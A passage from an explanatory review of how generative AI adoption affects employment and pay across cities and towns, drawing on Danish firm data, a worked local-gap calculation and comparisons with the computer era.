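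By late 2025, employment at the adopters was 11 per cent below its earlier trend, relative to non-adopters. Only adopters with fewer than 100 full-time-equivalent workers fell below trend, by about 15 per cent on average. Large adopters kept total employment on trend but moved jobs from exposed occupations to others. Among all adopters, employment fell 25 per cent below trend in exposed occupations and 7 per cent below in others. As in the American payroll data, firms cut hiring and left wages unchanged.

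Bonin and colleagues do not claim that AI caused the shortfall. A firm that expects to stop growing may adopt AI to save money, and it would then fall short even if the AI had no effect. The national effect is small so far because the shrinking adopters employ few people. Exposed industries did lose jobs, but adoption accounts for only about a quarter of the link between an industry's exposure and its losses. The rest arises because these industries contain more shrinking firms of every kind. Another Danish study, by Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), found that AI adoption was not the main cause of falling employment among early-career workers, according to the review in *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026).

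### How large the local gaps could become

The Danish figures allow a rough calculation of how AI might affect employment in a city and a town. In the first case, small firms that have adopted AI employ 10 per cent of workers in the city and 5 per cent in the town, and end up with 15 per cent fewer employees than they would otherwise have had. In the second case, adoption has spread, and firms that follow the Danish pattern employ 40 per cent of workers in both places. Exposed occupations make up 40 per cent of these firms' jobs in the city and 25 per cent in the town. Employment in those occupations ends up 25 per cent below what it would otherwise have been, and employment in the firms' other occupations ends up 7 per cent below.

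| | Jobs missing in the city | Jobs missing in the town | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few firms use AI, most of them in the city | 1.5% | 0.75% | 0.75 points |
| Many firms use AI in both places | 5.7% | 4.6% | 1.1 points |

In the second case both places lose far more jobs, but the gap between them grows only a little, because the city no longer leads in adoption. The calculation probably overstates the losses, because it assumes that people these firms do not hire find no other work. It also assumes that later adopters behave like those of 2023. The share of Danish firms using AI rose from 15 per cent in 2023 to 43 per cent in 2025, so researchers should soon be able to test this second assumption.

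The pay gap between places could widen even as the better-paid places lose jobs. Suppose 90 of every 100 workers in a city are experienced and earn $50 an hour, and 10 are juniors who earn $25, so the average is $47.50. If firms hire two fewer juniors, the average rises to about $48 without anyone getting a raise. The city's average pay would then pull further ahead of that in places with few such jobs, while the young people who would have taken the missing jobs are worse off.

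### Compared with computers

The American evidence fits the 2003 task model fairly well in one respect. Brynjolfsson and colleagues find that young workers lost ground in occupations that rely on codified knowledge, which people can write down and teach. Experienced workers' employment grew faster in occupations that rely on tacit knowledge, which people acquire through practice. Computers also replaced people in work that someone could write down as rules, but that was mostly clerical and factory work. AI can learn from textbooks and other people's code, so it can now take over work that relies on much of what new graduates know when they start their first job.

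In the first local studies of AI, which cover the years up to 2021, the losses were among workers without degrees, as they had been with computers. Since then, the warning signs in California have been among graduates. The places affected have changed less than the workers, since San Francisco, Seattle and New York were also highly exposed in Huang's data. Graduates in those cities had gained from computers.

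Local pay has not responded to generative AI as quickly as it seemed to respond to the internet. Forman and colleagues linked the internet to faster wage growth in some prosperous counties within about a year. More than three years after ChatGPT, pay shows no change in the American and Danish payroll studies, and posted wages fell where exposure was high in the Beijing study. But the American figure covers only base pay, so it would miss gains that engineers at AI companies receive as bonuses or shares. Those gains would go mostly to the Bay Area.

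AI could also change where graduates move. After 1980, they moved to cities where employers wanted to hire them, which pushed up rents there. If employers in those cities now hire fewer people in their early twenties, young graduates have less reason to move there. Fewer arrivals would hold down rents, leaving the workers who remain with more of their pay. None of the local studies described here follows people who move or adjusts wages for rent, so they cannot show whether this has begun.
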